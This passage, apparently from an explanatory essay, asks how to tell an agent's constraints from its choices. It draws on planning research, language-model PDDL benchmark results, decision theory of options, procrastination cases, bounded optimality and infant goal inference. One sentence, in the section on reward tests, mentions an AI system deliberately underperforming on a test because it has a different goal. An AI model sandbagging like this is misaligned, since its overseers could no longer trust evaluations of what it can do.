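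For 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated chance that they would stop looking ahead was higher after a large loss than after other moves. The researchers found no sign that people stopped less often in the groups where stopping cost them money, so they described this pruning as a reflex. Participants also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but this did not explain the pruning. A model in which people always looked to the end matched 77 per cent of their choices. The best model, which added pruning and an attraction to boxes that had paid well, matched 91 per cent.

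How far ahead the loss lay also mattered. In three-move problems, people in the 70-pence group could accept an early loss for the sake of the gain. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, the group tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain. The profitable plan was equally feasible in both cases, but the longer problem gave people more chances to stop before they reached it.

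Practice can make people plan further ahead. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, using a game they designed to be hard enough to need planning and simple enough to model. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so nobody can search them all.

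The researchers' model of a player scores a position quickly by counting patterns of pieces, then explores the line of play that looks best so far. Suppose Black's most promising move scores 2.3. The model checks White's replies and finds one that lowers the score to 0.3. The search then switches to another move if that one scores higher. This is *best-first search*. Unlike the greedy robot, it can return to an option it passed over. The model also drops unpromising branches and overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive person might. In games between 40 people, it predicted about 41 per cent of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. It also partly predicted how long players took and where they looked, which supports the idea that they were actually searching.

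Thirty people then played against computer opponents over five sessions. They improved by about 90 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a lead that should give a player a score of about 63 per cent against an opponent. The researchers attributed 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players' scoring of positions did not improve and may have got slightly worse. With experience, 1,000 users of a mobile version also planned more deeply and overlooked less. Their scoring of positions did improve, perhaps because they started with poorer judgement.

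The model estimated planning depth at around 4 to 6 moves, more than players reported. That estimate depends partly on when the model stops searching. It was lower when the model stopped once further search was unlikely to change the choice, but it still rose with expertise.

Looking further ahead doesn't guarantee a better move. When the researchers gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time planned more deeply but played no better. Judging by the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit.

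People also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first attempts at collecting gems with programs that planned between one and eight steps ahead. The best match was usually the program that looked exactly as far ahead as the problem required. A model of expert play based on the four-in-a-row work looks about five moves ahead. For unfamiliar games, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes a much shallower search. A single number for how far someone plans would therefore predict their behaviour poorly across tasks.

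### Keeping to a plan

An agent that reconsidered its plan at every step would get little done. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people avoid this by forming *intentions*, which are commitments to future action that they don't normally reopen. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. He still has to get from his hotel to the airport. He doesn't consider the afternoon limousine, because he has already planned to meet an old friend that afternoon. He only weighs the cab against the bus, comparing speed and convenience with cost.

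Bratman calls this effect of earlier plans a "filter of admissibility". It removes options that a person could take but that clash with plans already made, whereas Elster's filter of constraints removes what the person cannot do. The limousine is still feasible, because Bratman could take it and let his friend down. Settling the flight in advance also lets other people make plans, such as his wife's plan to meet him when he lands.

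Donald Davidson, by contrast, had compared intentions to interim reports of what seems best given what the agent now believes. He saw no general reason to act on an intention if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman replied that reconsidering has disadvantages of its own. Suppose the robot is driving to the mill when it learns that another street has opened. If stopping at the kerb to replan would take three minutes and save two minutes of driving, the robot should keep to its route, even though it would choose the new street if it were starting afresh.

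The robot can't know the saving until it has replanned, so it needs a rule of thumb for when to replan. Bratman thinks people mostly rely on habits, which he judges by how well they work out over time. He imagines someone on the way to the theatre who finds that a string quartet is playing nearby. If their habit of ignoring such discoveries is reasonable, it can be reasonable to carry on to the theatre, even if a fresh decision would have favoured the concert. If so, two people with the same beliefs, tastes and options can reasonably do different things because one of them made a plan earlier. An observer would need to know about that plan to predict how their actions will differ.

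*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns Bratman's account into a design for an artificial agent. One part of the agent generates ways to complete its existing plans, and another generates options when its surroundings change. A *compatibility filter* removes options that conflict with current plans, and the agent deliberates about the rest. A *filter override* can bring a conflicting option back for consideration if it looks important enough. If the override reacts to everything, the agent keeps reopening its plans and the filter saves no effort, but if it reacts to too little, the agent misses serious problems and good opportunities.

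The 1988 design did not specify what should trigger the override. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that the check has to take less computation than full deliberation, since otherwise the agent might as well deliberate every time. The check therefore can't perfectly predict what deliberation would conclude. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough on some dimension the agent can assess with almost no effort. Someone who has booked a trip to a Broadway musical might reconsider on hearing that a favourite artist is playing in their home town the same night, before comparing ticket prices or train times.

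### Plans written by language models

Language models can write a plan without checking that each step is possible. Asked to deliver a package from Paris to London, a model might tell a truck to drive to London and unload a package it was never told to load. The plan fails at the last step because the precondition for unloading, that the package is in the truck, doesn't hold. The model has chosen an infeasible plan, much as the robot with the faulty map did when it chose the bridge.

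Planning researchers detect such errors by describing tasks in a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which specifies each action's preconditions and effects. A program called a validator starts from the initial situation, checks each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then checks whether the plan has reached the goal.

Language models can now do at least some planning, although several studies from 2023 and 2024 found that they could not reliably solve even simple tasks of this kind, and some researchers concluded that they couldn't plan at all. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains, including stacking blocks, running a lift and pushing boxes around a grid. Their block-stacking tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five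 in a test that earlier studies often used. Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools. The researchers also ran *classical planners*, programs built to search for plans, for comparison, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Later versions of the study added models from 2026.

The researchers also gave the models a second version of every task in which random strings replaced the names of all actions and objects. The numbers of tasks solved, out of 360, were:

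| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, solved more of the ordinary tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The models could also produce long plans without errors. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift.

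Changing the names does not change which plans work, so the drop in the second column must come from how the models find plans. They evidently rely on the ordinary meanings of words such as "truck" and "load". The best model now relies on them much less than its predecessors did. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised familiar puzzles despite the random names, which may have helped it. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with ordinary names.

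Performance still varied between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. But Gemini solved only 15 of the 45 box-pushing tasks, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 22, and 16 of the 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 31. The planners also used far less computation, typically solving a task within seconds on one processor core, and they remain much better at finding the shortest plan.

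Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so the models did not have to find the shortest one. When stacking blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers, even where it could have kept part of an existing tower. An observer who knew of this tendency would predict the model's moves better than one who calculated the shortest plan, which would often give the wrong moves.

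Results on PlanBench, an older and easier test, are similar. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash solved about 97 per cent of tasks on average without help. The smaller GPT-5-mini solved about 77 per cent alone and 92 per cent with a system that used formal planning. Special training can also raise success rates. In *LLM Planning Success*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Sturtevant reported training language models to succeed at least 99 per cent of the time on problems such as the Towers of Hanoi, though in some cases the models did not generalise.

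A developer can make a model's plans more dependable by running a validator on each one and asking the model for another whenever a precondition fails. This guarantees only that the plan works in the formal description. If the description understates the charge needed to cross the bridge, as the robot's faulty map did, the validator will approve a plan that fails.

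## Where does the line between constraint and choice fall?

The delivery robot's battery is a constraint, and its preference for speed is part of how it chooses among plans. Other influences are harder to classify. A hiker may turn back from a stream because she doubts she can cross it. A professor may never write a review she had time to write, and a chess player may lose because his clock ran out before he found the winning move. In each case a good plan was feasible in one sense but not in another, and an observer who misclassifies the obstacle will also misjudge what would remove it.

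### Beliefs about ability

Decision theory tells an agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Hedden (2012) points out in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that this formula can score any proposition. "Someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago" would score very well, but nobody can make it true now. The theory therefore needs a separate account of what an agent's options are.

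In Hedden's test case, a hiker named Jane comes to a fast creek with water up to mid-thigh. She can ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream, or turn back. Fording it would be best, because it avoids a detour, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for not fording the creek, and an observer who knew her doubts wouldn't expect her to.

The formula goes wrong here because "fording the creek" includes getting across. Suppose Jane values a crossing at 10, the walk upstream at 6 and being swept away at −40, and thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of getting across if she tries. Fording the creek scores 10, because she reaches the far bank whenever she fords it. Trying to ford it scores $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-40) = -5$. An observer who listed "ford the creek" as an option would wrongly predict that she wades in.

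Hedden sets three conditions for something to be an agent's option. She must be able to do it, she must believe that she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same option. He supports the last condition with the case of Jane, who can cross her creek, and Twin Jane, who has the same mind but can't cross hers. If abilities alone determined their options, the theory would predict that Jane wades in and Twin Jane goes home, even though they have the same beliefs and desires.

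Hedden's solution is that an agent's options are the decisions she can make now. Jane can't be sure of fording the creek, but she can decide to try. He argues that which decisions a person can make depends only on her own mind. On Bratman's view, for example, she can decide to do anything unless she believes she would fail to do it.

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, proves that the conditions conflict. The proof uses only the first condition (ability) and the last (same mind, same options):

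1. Any agent could have a mental duplicate who dies in the next instant, for example under a bus she didn't see.
2. Acting takes time, and so does deciding, so the duplicate can't carry out any of her apparent options.
3. By the ability condition, she therefore has no options.
4. So every agent could have a duplicate with no options.
5. By the last condition, an agent has no options if she could have a duplicate with none.
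6. So nobody ever has any options.

Koon gives up the other condition but keeps the ability condition, because without it the theory could require people to do the impossible, such as cure cancer last Tuesday. What a person can decide then depends partly on the outside world. Koon imagines a guardian angel who would alter a man's brain if he were about to decide to jump into a woodchipper. The man buys lottery tickets instead of investing his savings, and the angel never has to act. The man has lost an option without knowing it, but he behaves as he would have without the angel.

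Once options depend on the world, Koon sees no reason to restrict them to decisions, and proposes that they are combinations of the smallest movements a person can control. This makes the list of options enormous, since setting off for Damascus left foot first is a different option from setting off right foot first. Hedden has dropped the condition that an agent must believe she can do something for it to be an option. According to Koon, Hedden found no way for decision theory to handle people who are unsure of their options, such as someone who thinks she can probably walk a tightrope across a canyon.

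John Pollock had already objected, in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002), that decision theory assumes agents can do whatever they choose. He describes someone who would rather see a film than stay at home with a book, but can only get to the cinema by bus, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a bus strike. The expected value of going to the film ignores the strike, because it covers only the cases in which the person gets there.

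Replacing "go" with "try to go" deals with the strike, but people can't always try, because what they can try depends on what they believe. Suppose someone throws a wooden block into an incinerator and asks you to paint it red. If you believe the block is gone, nothing you do would count as trying to paint it, even if the burning was a trick and the block is safe. If it really burned but you think it is sitting in front of some paint sprayers, you can try to paint it by switching them on, though the attempt will fail.

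Pollock's replacement for expected utility takes both into account:

$$U(A) = P(\text{can try } A)\,\big[\,EV(\text{try } A) - EV(\text{nothing} \mid \text{can try } A)\,\big]$$

Here $EV$ is expected value, and "nothing" means trying none of the alternatives. Suppose you receive $10 whatever you do. Action A brings another $10, but you have only an even chance of being able to try it. Action B brings another $1 for certain. Multiplying each action's total payoff by the chance of being able to try it gives $10 for A and $11 for B, which wrongly favours B. Pollock's formula multiplies only the extra money by that chance, so A scores $5 and B scores $1.

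Pollock also rejects the idea that people choose between decisions rather than actions. Deciding to run for Congress might anger a man's wife even if she would be delighted once he ran, and Pollock thinks her anger has no bearing on whether he should run. Hedden's counterexample is a man who believes that God punishes people for deciding to skip church but not for sleeping through the alarm. Pollock may be right about which action is worth choosing, but Hedden has the better case for predicting behaviour, since a man who fears punishment for deciding to stay at home is less likely to decide to do so.

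Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, describes an agent who believes her options are A and B when they are really A and C. Both B and C have higher expected utility than A. Decision theory shouldn't predict C, because she doesn't know about it, or B, because she can't do it. With 10 units of charge, the delivery robot would be in the same position if the ramp were closed and its map had both errors described earlier. It would believe it could take the road or the bridge when it could really take the road or the park, so a fast robot would try the bridge.

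The robot's behaviour is easy to predict in two steps. Let $\hat F$ be the set of plans the agent believes it can carry out, and $p(a, \hat F)$ the probability that it attempts plan $a$. If $T(o \mid a)$ is the probability that the attempt leads to outcome $o$ in the world as it really is, then

$$P(o) = \sum_{a \in \hat F} p(a, \hat F)\, T(o \mid a).$$

An agent chooses among the options it believes it has, but its real options determine whether it succeeds. Jane and Twin Jane have the same $p$ but different $T$. If both are confident, both wade in and only Jane gets across. If both have doubts, both may walk upstream, in which case their behaviour doesn't reveal the difference in their abilities.

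Schwarz's proposal fits this division. He imagines a robot that sends its motors a command to move left and expects to move with probability 0.8, because a wall or a slippery floor might stop it. If it learns that the floor is probably wet, that probability might fall to 0.5. Schwarz treats the command as the option and lets the robot learn from experience what usually follows. He thinks human choices work similarly, except that people can't describe most of their "commands". For example, a marksman controls thousands of slightly different ways of holding his rifle but can't say how they differ.

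An agent may leave a feasible plan out of $\hat F$ for different reasons. *Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference abstract, defines options as courses of behaviour that an agent represents to herself and takes to be feasible for her. One teenager may never have imagined becoming a doctor, while another may imagine it vividly but believe that people like her can't do it. A careers talk might be enough for the first, but the second already knows about the career and needs a reason to change her view of herself.

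### Choices the agent has yet to make

A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer, but if she agrees and doesn't write it, the student will get no offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, receive mediocre comments and get a second-rate offer. Procrastinate can write the review, but if she agrees, she will freely choose not to. The philosopher Holly Smith devised the case in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the two classic answers to it.

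*Actualists* say that Procrastinate ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing would. *Possibilists* say that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of actions she can perform. But if she agrees and then behaves as expected, the student gets nothing. Actualists, meanwhile, excuse her from helping because of a fault she could overcome.

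The two sides disagree about what Procrastinate ought to do, but both accept that she could write the review and that she won't. Writing it is therefore in her feasible set, and procrastination is part of her selection process. But when she answers the student today, she has to plan around her future procrastination as she would around a bus strike.

Cohen and Timmerman give numbers for a similar case in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. Alice's ex-partner has invited her to his wedding. If she goes and stays sober, the total effect on everyone's happiness is +20. If she goes and drinks, it is −20, and if she declines and works on a paper, it is +15. Suppose Alice cares about this total and thinks she would stay sober with probability $q$. Accepting is then worth $20q - 20(1-q) = 40q - 20$, which is more than 15 only if $q$ is above 0.875. An observer needs to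 know $q$ to predict her reply, but needs the true probability that she would stay sober to predict what happens at the wedding. If $q$ is 0.95 and the true probability is 0.1, she will accept and probably drink.

Hedden treats Procrastinate as he treats Jane. If she believes that she wouldn't keep to a decision to agree and write, then on Bratman's view she can't make that decision, and the best decision left to her is to decline. Douglas Portmore takes a middle position in *What Are Our Options?*, where he counts as options the actions an agent can "scrupulously" secure. Roughly, these are the actions she would perform if she now formed the right intentions, provided those intentions are permissible. Some procrastinators would write the review if they firmly resolved to today, while others would soon break any resolution they made. An observer needs to know which kind Procrastinate is to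 predict what a stern talk from the head of department would achieve.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that an agent should not assign probabilities to her options while she is choosing between them. On this view, even if Procrastinate can predict her own behaviour next month, she should not predict the answer she is about to give the student. Suppose an agent is choosing between *a* and *b* and prefers *a*. Someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she chooses *a*. She can take the bet and then choose *a*, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $10 for it. If that price measures how likely she thinks *a* is, she is certain of choosing *a*. But then *b* is no longer a serious possibility for her, and she has nothing left to decide. Levi thinks that assigning these probabilities would be useless for making the choice, though not contradictory.

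In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz objected that an agent willing to take the bet and do *a* together may not be willing to take the bet on its own, because she may doubt that she will go through with *a*. Levi replied that an agent with such doubts isn't fully in control of *a*, so *a* isn't yet one of her options. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments for Levi's thesis and suggests several uses for the probabilities Levi thinks useless. The betting argument shows that the price of the bet reflects the agent's control over the result, but she may still have an opinion about what she will do.

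Levi's argument doesn't apply to an outsider. A colleague who bets on Procrastinate's reply can't win by choosing it for her, so the price he will pay for the bet can reflect what he expects her to do. Levi also lets an agent assign probabilities to her own actions when she isn't deliberating about them. Procrastinate can therefore choose her reply today while putting the chance that she will write the review at 5 per cent. Next month, when she is deciding whether to write it, she can no longer assign that a probability on Levi's view.

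Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) also formulates a limit on outsiders, the claim that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and her situation and even if her decision procedure involves no chance. One such limit arises with a robot that takes the road whenever someone tells it that it will take the park, and otherwise takes the park. Any forecast of its route that the robot hears will be wrong, but an observer who keeps quiet can predict the route every time.

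### Limits on thinking

A chess player with ten seconds left may have no way of finding the winning move in time. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian dealt with this kind of limit in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by evaluating programs instead of actions. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment:

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E, U)$$

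$M$ is the machine and $L_M$ is the set of programs it can run. $V$ is the expected utility, under the utility function $U$, of running program $l$ on $M$ in environment $E$. Time spent computing counts against a program because the world keeps changing in the meantime.

Suppose traffic reshuffles the six journey times from the robot's new district every morning. The robot knows that the routes take 13, 16, 18, 18, 19 and 21 minutes, but not which is which, and it has to stand at the depot while it checks them one at a time. Its average total time depends on its program and its processor:

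| Program | Half a minute per check | Two minutes per check |
|---|---|---|
| Check until it finds the 13-minute route | 14.75 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Check until it finds a route of 16 minutes or less | 15.7 minutes | 19.2 minutes |
| Take any route without checking | 17.5 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

Of these three programs, the first is best for the fast processor and the last is best for the slow one. If the times never changed, the best program for either processor would store the 13-minute route and do no checking. Bounded optimality therefore depends on the range of situations the agent faces as well as on its hardware.

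Bounded optimality moves the line between constraint and choice, so that the machine constrains which programs can run and the program selects the plan. An observer who knows the machine, the environment and the goal can predict behaviour only if the best program has already been found and installed. Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct provably optimal programs for a restricted class of designs. For harder cases they defined a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets this standard if, given a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on sufficiently complex problems as the best program does on the original machine.

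*Resource-rational analysis*, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have done much to develop, applies the same idea to people. Researchers specify a problem, the mental operations available for solving it, and how much time and effort each one takes. They then work out which strategy makes the best use of those operations and compare it with what people do. If the two differ, they revise their assumptions and try again.

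For example, suppose a diner compares two restaurants by imagining an evening at each, and each comparison favours restaurant A with probability 0.7. Suppose also that A really is the better choice with probability 0.7. If she makes one comparison, she picks the better restaurant with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If she makes three and goes with the majority, the probability rises to about 0.61, and no number of comparisons can raise it above 0.7. When imagining takes effort, stopping after one comparison may be the efficient choice, even if it looks careless.

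An agent that tries to work out how long to think runs into a regress. It has to estimate what further thought would gain, which itself takes thought, so it must first decide how long to spend on the estimate, and so on. Bounded optimality stops the regress because a designer, evolution or past learning has already done the optimising and settled when the program stops. This works as an account of what would be best for the agent, but it doesn't guarantee that real agents have the best program, because designers and evolution have limits too.

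The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that optimising under constraints is more demanding than ordinary optimising, because the calculation must also include the time and effort that thinking takes. He thinks people rely on simple rules instead. For example, a fielder catches a high ball by watching it and running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, without calculating where it will land. Defenders of resource-rational analysis reply that the theorist does the calculation, and the fielder only needs a good rule. This answers Gigerenzer's first objection. He also argues that in many real situations nobody can list the possible outcomes or their probabilities, which is harder to answer because it applies to the theorist too.

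An analyst who saw the robot set off without checking could call that choice optimal among these programs by assuming that each check takes more than about 1.3 minutes. With enough freedom to choose assumptions like this, an analyst could explain almost any behaviour after the event. To predict the robot's behaviour, the analyst has to time a check separately.

### Options that shape desires, and desires that shape options

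So far, the agent's desires have stayed the same when its options changed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster studied cases where desires change too. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation*, in which people come to want something less because they can't have it, without intending to change their minds.

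The fox's loss of interest in the grapes affects what he eats only if someone lowers the vine. An observer who remembers that he used to love grapes will then expect him to eat them at once, while one who has just asked him will expect him to walk past. Preferences of this kind tend to reverse once the option returns, though perhaps not immediately, so either observer could be wrong. A fox who had tasted the grapes and disliked them would be easier to predict, because lowering the vine wouldn't change his opinion. A survey of what people want under tight constraints can therefore be a poor guide to what they will do when the constraints loosen.

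Desires can also change options. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Elster calls such moves *precommitment*. Professor Procrastinate could give a colleague a $500 cheque to cash if she hasn't finished the review by Friday. If putting it off feels worth $200 to her on the day, the cheque should be enough to make her write. The rope removes an option and the cheque only makes one more expensive, but both turn an earlier choice into a later constraint. An observer therefore has to date the feasible set. On Monday, giving away the cheque is one of Procrastinate's choices. On Friday, the risk of losing $500 is one of her constraints. (People also bind themselves to influence rivals, but here her only opponent is herself on Friday.)

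### Does the obstacle yield to a bigger reward?

One working test for hard cases is whether a strong enough incentive would get the agent past the obstacle. If it would, the obstacle belongs to the selection process; otherwise, it is a constraint. Procrastinate would probably write the review for $10,000, so her delay comes from how she chooses. No reward would get the robot across the bridge on 10 units of charge, so its limited charge is a constraint. By this test, the disputed rule in Gode and Sunder's market belongs to the selection process, since a buyer who refuses to bid more than an item is worth to her would bid more if someone covered her loss.

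The test fails when an agent lacks knowledge. A thief facing a safe with a million possible combinations can physically dial the right one, but he doesn't know which it is, and a larger reward wouldn't change that. Schwarz's marksman likewise might have no idea how to win a prize for setting his joints at certain exact angles, even if he had held his rifle that way a minute earlier.

Some selection processes don't respond to rewards at all. The random robot takes the park a third of the time however much its owner would pay for a fast delivery, so this test implies that something keeps it off the park on the other trips, though nothing does except its program. A person with a severe fear of spiders may refuse to touch one for any sum, and Hedden suggests that someone may be so averse to murder that he can't even decide to commit one. An AI system that deliberately underperforms on a test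 may also ignore a reward, because it has a different goal.

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Hedden cites, someone offers you a large sum if you now decide to drink a toxin that will make you temporarily ill. You will get the money for deciding, even if you don't then drink the toxin. Since you know you will have no reason to drink once the money is yours, you can't sincerely decide to, however large the sum. If the reward were for drinking, you could easily decide to drink.

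Incentives can overcome physical limits if the agent has time. A large prize won't enable an untrained person to lift 150 kilograms this afternoon, but it might pay for a year of training. The owner of the delivery robot could buy a bigger battery. The test therefore needs a time limit, and it will classify some obstacles differently if that limit is a year rather than an hour.

A better test follows from the definition of the feasible set: if the agent made the right attempt, would it succeed? The two tests agree on some cases and disagree on others:

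| Case | Would a large reward change the result? | Would the right attempt succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Procrastinate writes the review | yes | yes |
| The robot crosses the bridge on 10 units | no | no |
| The thief opens the safe | no | yes |
| The random robot takes the park every time | no | yes |
| The chess player wins with ten seconds left | hardly | yes |
| The untrained person lifts 150 kilograms | not today | not today |

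When the right attempt would succeed but a reward makes no difference, the obstacle is something in the selection process other than a lack of motivation. The thief needs the combination, the chess player needs more time or a better search method, and the random robot needs a new program.

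## Can an observer tell from behaviour which of the two was at work?

An observer who can offer an agent rewards or arrange a second attempt can often find out what is limiting it. Most observers can only watch the agent take one route and have to work out whether it preferred that route or had no other. Infants can solve simple problems of this kind before they can talk.

Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, repeatedly showed infants an animation in which a ball jumped over a barrier and came to rest beside a second ball. They then removed the barrier and showed two new scenes, one in which the ball jumped as before and one in which it went straight to the second ball, which the infants had never seen it do. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and they looked longer at the familiar jump. Csibra (2003)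 reports in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* that 9-month-olds did the same. Infants who had first seen the ball jump with the barrier behind it, blocking nothing, did not show this preference.

An infant who had only learned that this ball jumps would have found the straight path more surprising. The infants seem to have assumed that the goal stayed the same and expected the action to change when the constraint did.

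Infants can also work out a constraint from an action. In another experiment that Csibra describes, a screen hid the part of the scene that the ball jumped over. When the researchers removed the screen, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was no barrier behind it. Infants can work out a goal too. In an unfinished chase, a big ball took a detour round a gap that only the small ball could fit through. When the researchers widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball still went round. Infants can apparently work out any one of the constraints, the goal and the action from the other two, but only by assuming that the ball takes an efficient path, because a jump would be poor evidence of a barrier if balls sometimes jumped for no reason.

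Later work supports this assumption. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked for 10.3 seconds on average when an agent took the harder of two ways to a goal, and for 8.1 seconds when it took the easier one. A well-known imitation study offers less secure support. An adult switched on a light with her forehead, and fewer infants copied her if she had been holding a blanket round her shoulders, as if they realised her hands were busy. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) made different parts of the scene more eye-catching and got the opposite pattern. They concluded that distraction explained the original result better.

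### Working back from a path to a goal

Adults make similar inferences, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put them into mathematical form. A planner starts with a goal and finds a path. An observer can work backwards by asking which goal would have made the observed path sensible. With $G$ for the goal, $A$ for the actions and $E$ for the environment, Bayes' rule gives

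$$P(G \mid A, E) \propto P(A \mid G, E)\,P(G \mid E).$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way. To calculate it, Baker and colleagues solved a Markov decision process for each goal and assumed that agents usually, but not always, take the better actions. The second factor is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. Dividing each product by the total for all goals makes the goals' probabilities add up to 1.

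The same rule works for kinds of robot. Suppose an observer knows that the delivery robot has 10 units of charge, and thinks it equally likely to be the fast robot, the thrifty one or the random one. The robot then takes the park. The fast robot always would, the thrifty one never would, and the random one would a third of the time, so the chance that this is the fast robot rises to 75 per cent and the chance that it is the random one falls to 25 per cent. The observer can now predict that, with 12 units, the robot would take the bridge with probability $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25$, or about 81 per cent. If the robot had started with 7 units, all three kinds would have taken the road, and the observer would have learned nothing about its kind.

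Baker and colleagues tested their model on 16 people, who watched "aliens" cross a grid of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the aliens' way. When the wall was solid, an alien that walked round its end could have been heading for goal A or B, and people rated the two about equally likely. When a gap offered a short cut to B, people who saw the same path rated B much less likely, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap.

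Across 99 such scenes, people's ratings correlated at 0.97 with a model in which the goal could change along the way, and at 0.82 with one in which it couldn't. A crude rule, that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards, did almost as well as the better model, at 0.96. The rule failed mainly where the last step fitted both A and B. People who had seen the alien ignore the gap still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while under the rule the two were almost equally likely. So people use the whole path, at least in mazes like these.

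The participants had a great advantage over most observers because they could see the entire maze and knew that the aliens couldn't walk through walls. The model also assumed that the aliens knew the maze. An earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do when its constraints changed, which also requires knowing the constraints. Someone who sees the delivery robot on the road but doesn't know its charge can't tell whether it is a thrifty robot with a full battery or a fast one with 7 units.

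### A commuter who takes the train one day in five

The economist Charles Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, dealt with observers who see choices but not the options. The probability of choosing option $i$ is

$$P(i) = \sum_{C} Q(C)\,P(i \mid C),$$

where $Q(C)$ is the probability that the agent's options are the set $C$, and $P(i \mid C)$ is the probability that the agent chooses $i$ from that set.

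Consider a commuter who drives on most days and takes the train on 20 per cent of them. Her options are either the car and the train or, on days without a service, just the car. At least three explanations fit her record equally well, and they give very different forecasts for a new service that runs every day:

| Days on which the train runs | How often she takes it when it runs | Train days now | Train days with a daily service |
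|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Ten years of such records would give a more precise estimate of the 20 per cent but would not show which row is right. A timetable would show that, but the forecast in the last column also depends on her being as keen on the train on the added days as on the current ones. Suppose the train now runs only in the warmest 40 per cent of the year, when she often prefers to cycle. A daily service would raise her train days to 80 per cent if she would take it on every colder day, but leave them at 20 per cent if she would never take it in the cold. According to *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020), most applied research assumes that options and tastes are not linked in this way.

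$C$ can also be the set of options the commuter considers. Perhaps the train runs daily but she thinks of it on only 40 per cent of mornings. The arithmetic is the same as in the second row, but a more frequent service would not make her take the train more often, while a reminder on her phone might. If an analyst places no limits on what people consider, any choices are consistent with any preferences, as Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) show in *Revealed Attentional Interference*. The analyst can always suppose that the commuter thought only of the train on one day in five and only of the car on the others, so her choices are no evidence of which she prefers.

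An observer can learn something about people's preferences by assuming only that they considered some minimum number of options. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, used this assumption to study how American households choose a deductible, the part of a car-insurance claim they pay themselves. If a company offers five deductibles and a household considers at least three, for example, the one it picks must be among the three it likes best. The choices of more than three in four households could be explained only by limited option sets, and with such sets, mild aversion to risk was enough to explain the data. Earlier researchers who assumed that households considered every option had reported implausibly strong aversion, so some of them may have mistaken a missing option for fear of risk. The data don't show why the options were missing.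 The insurer may never have quoted some deductibles, or the household may have dismissed them.

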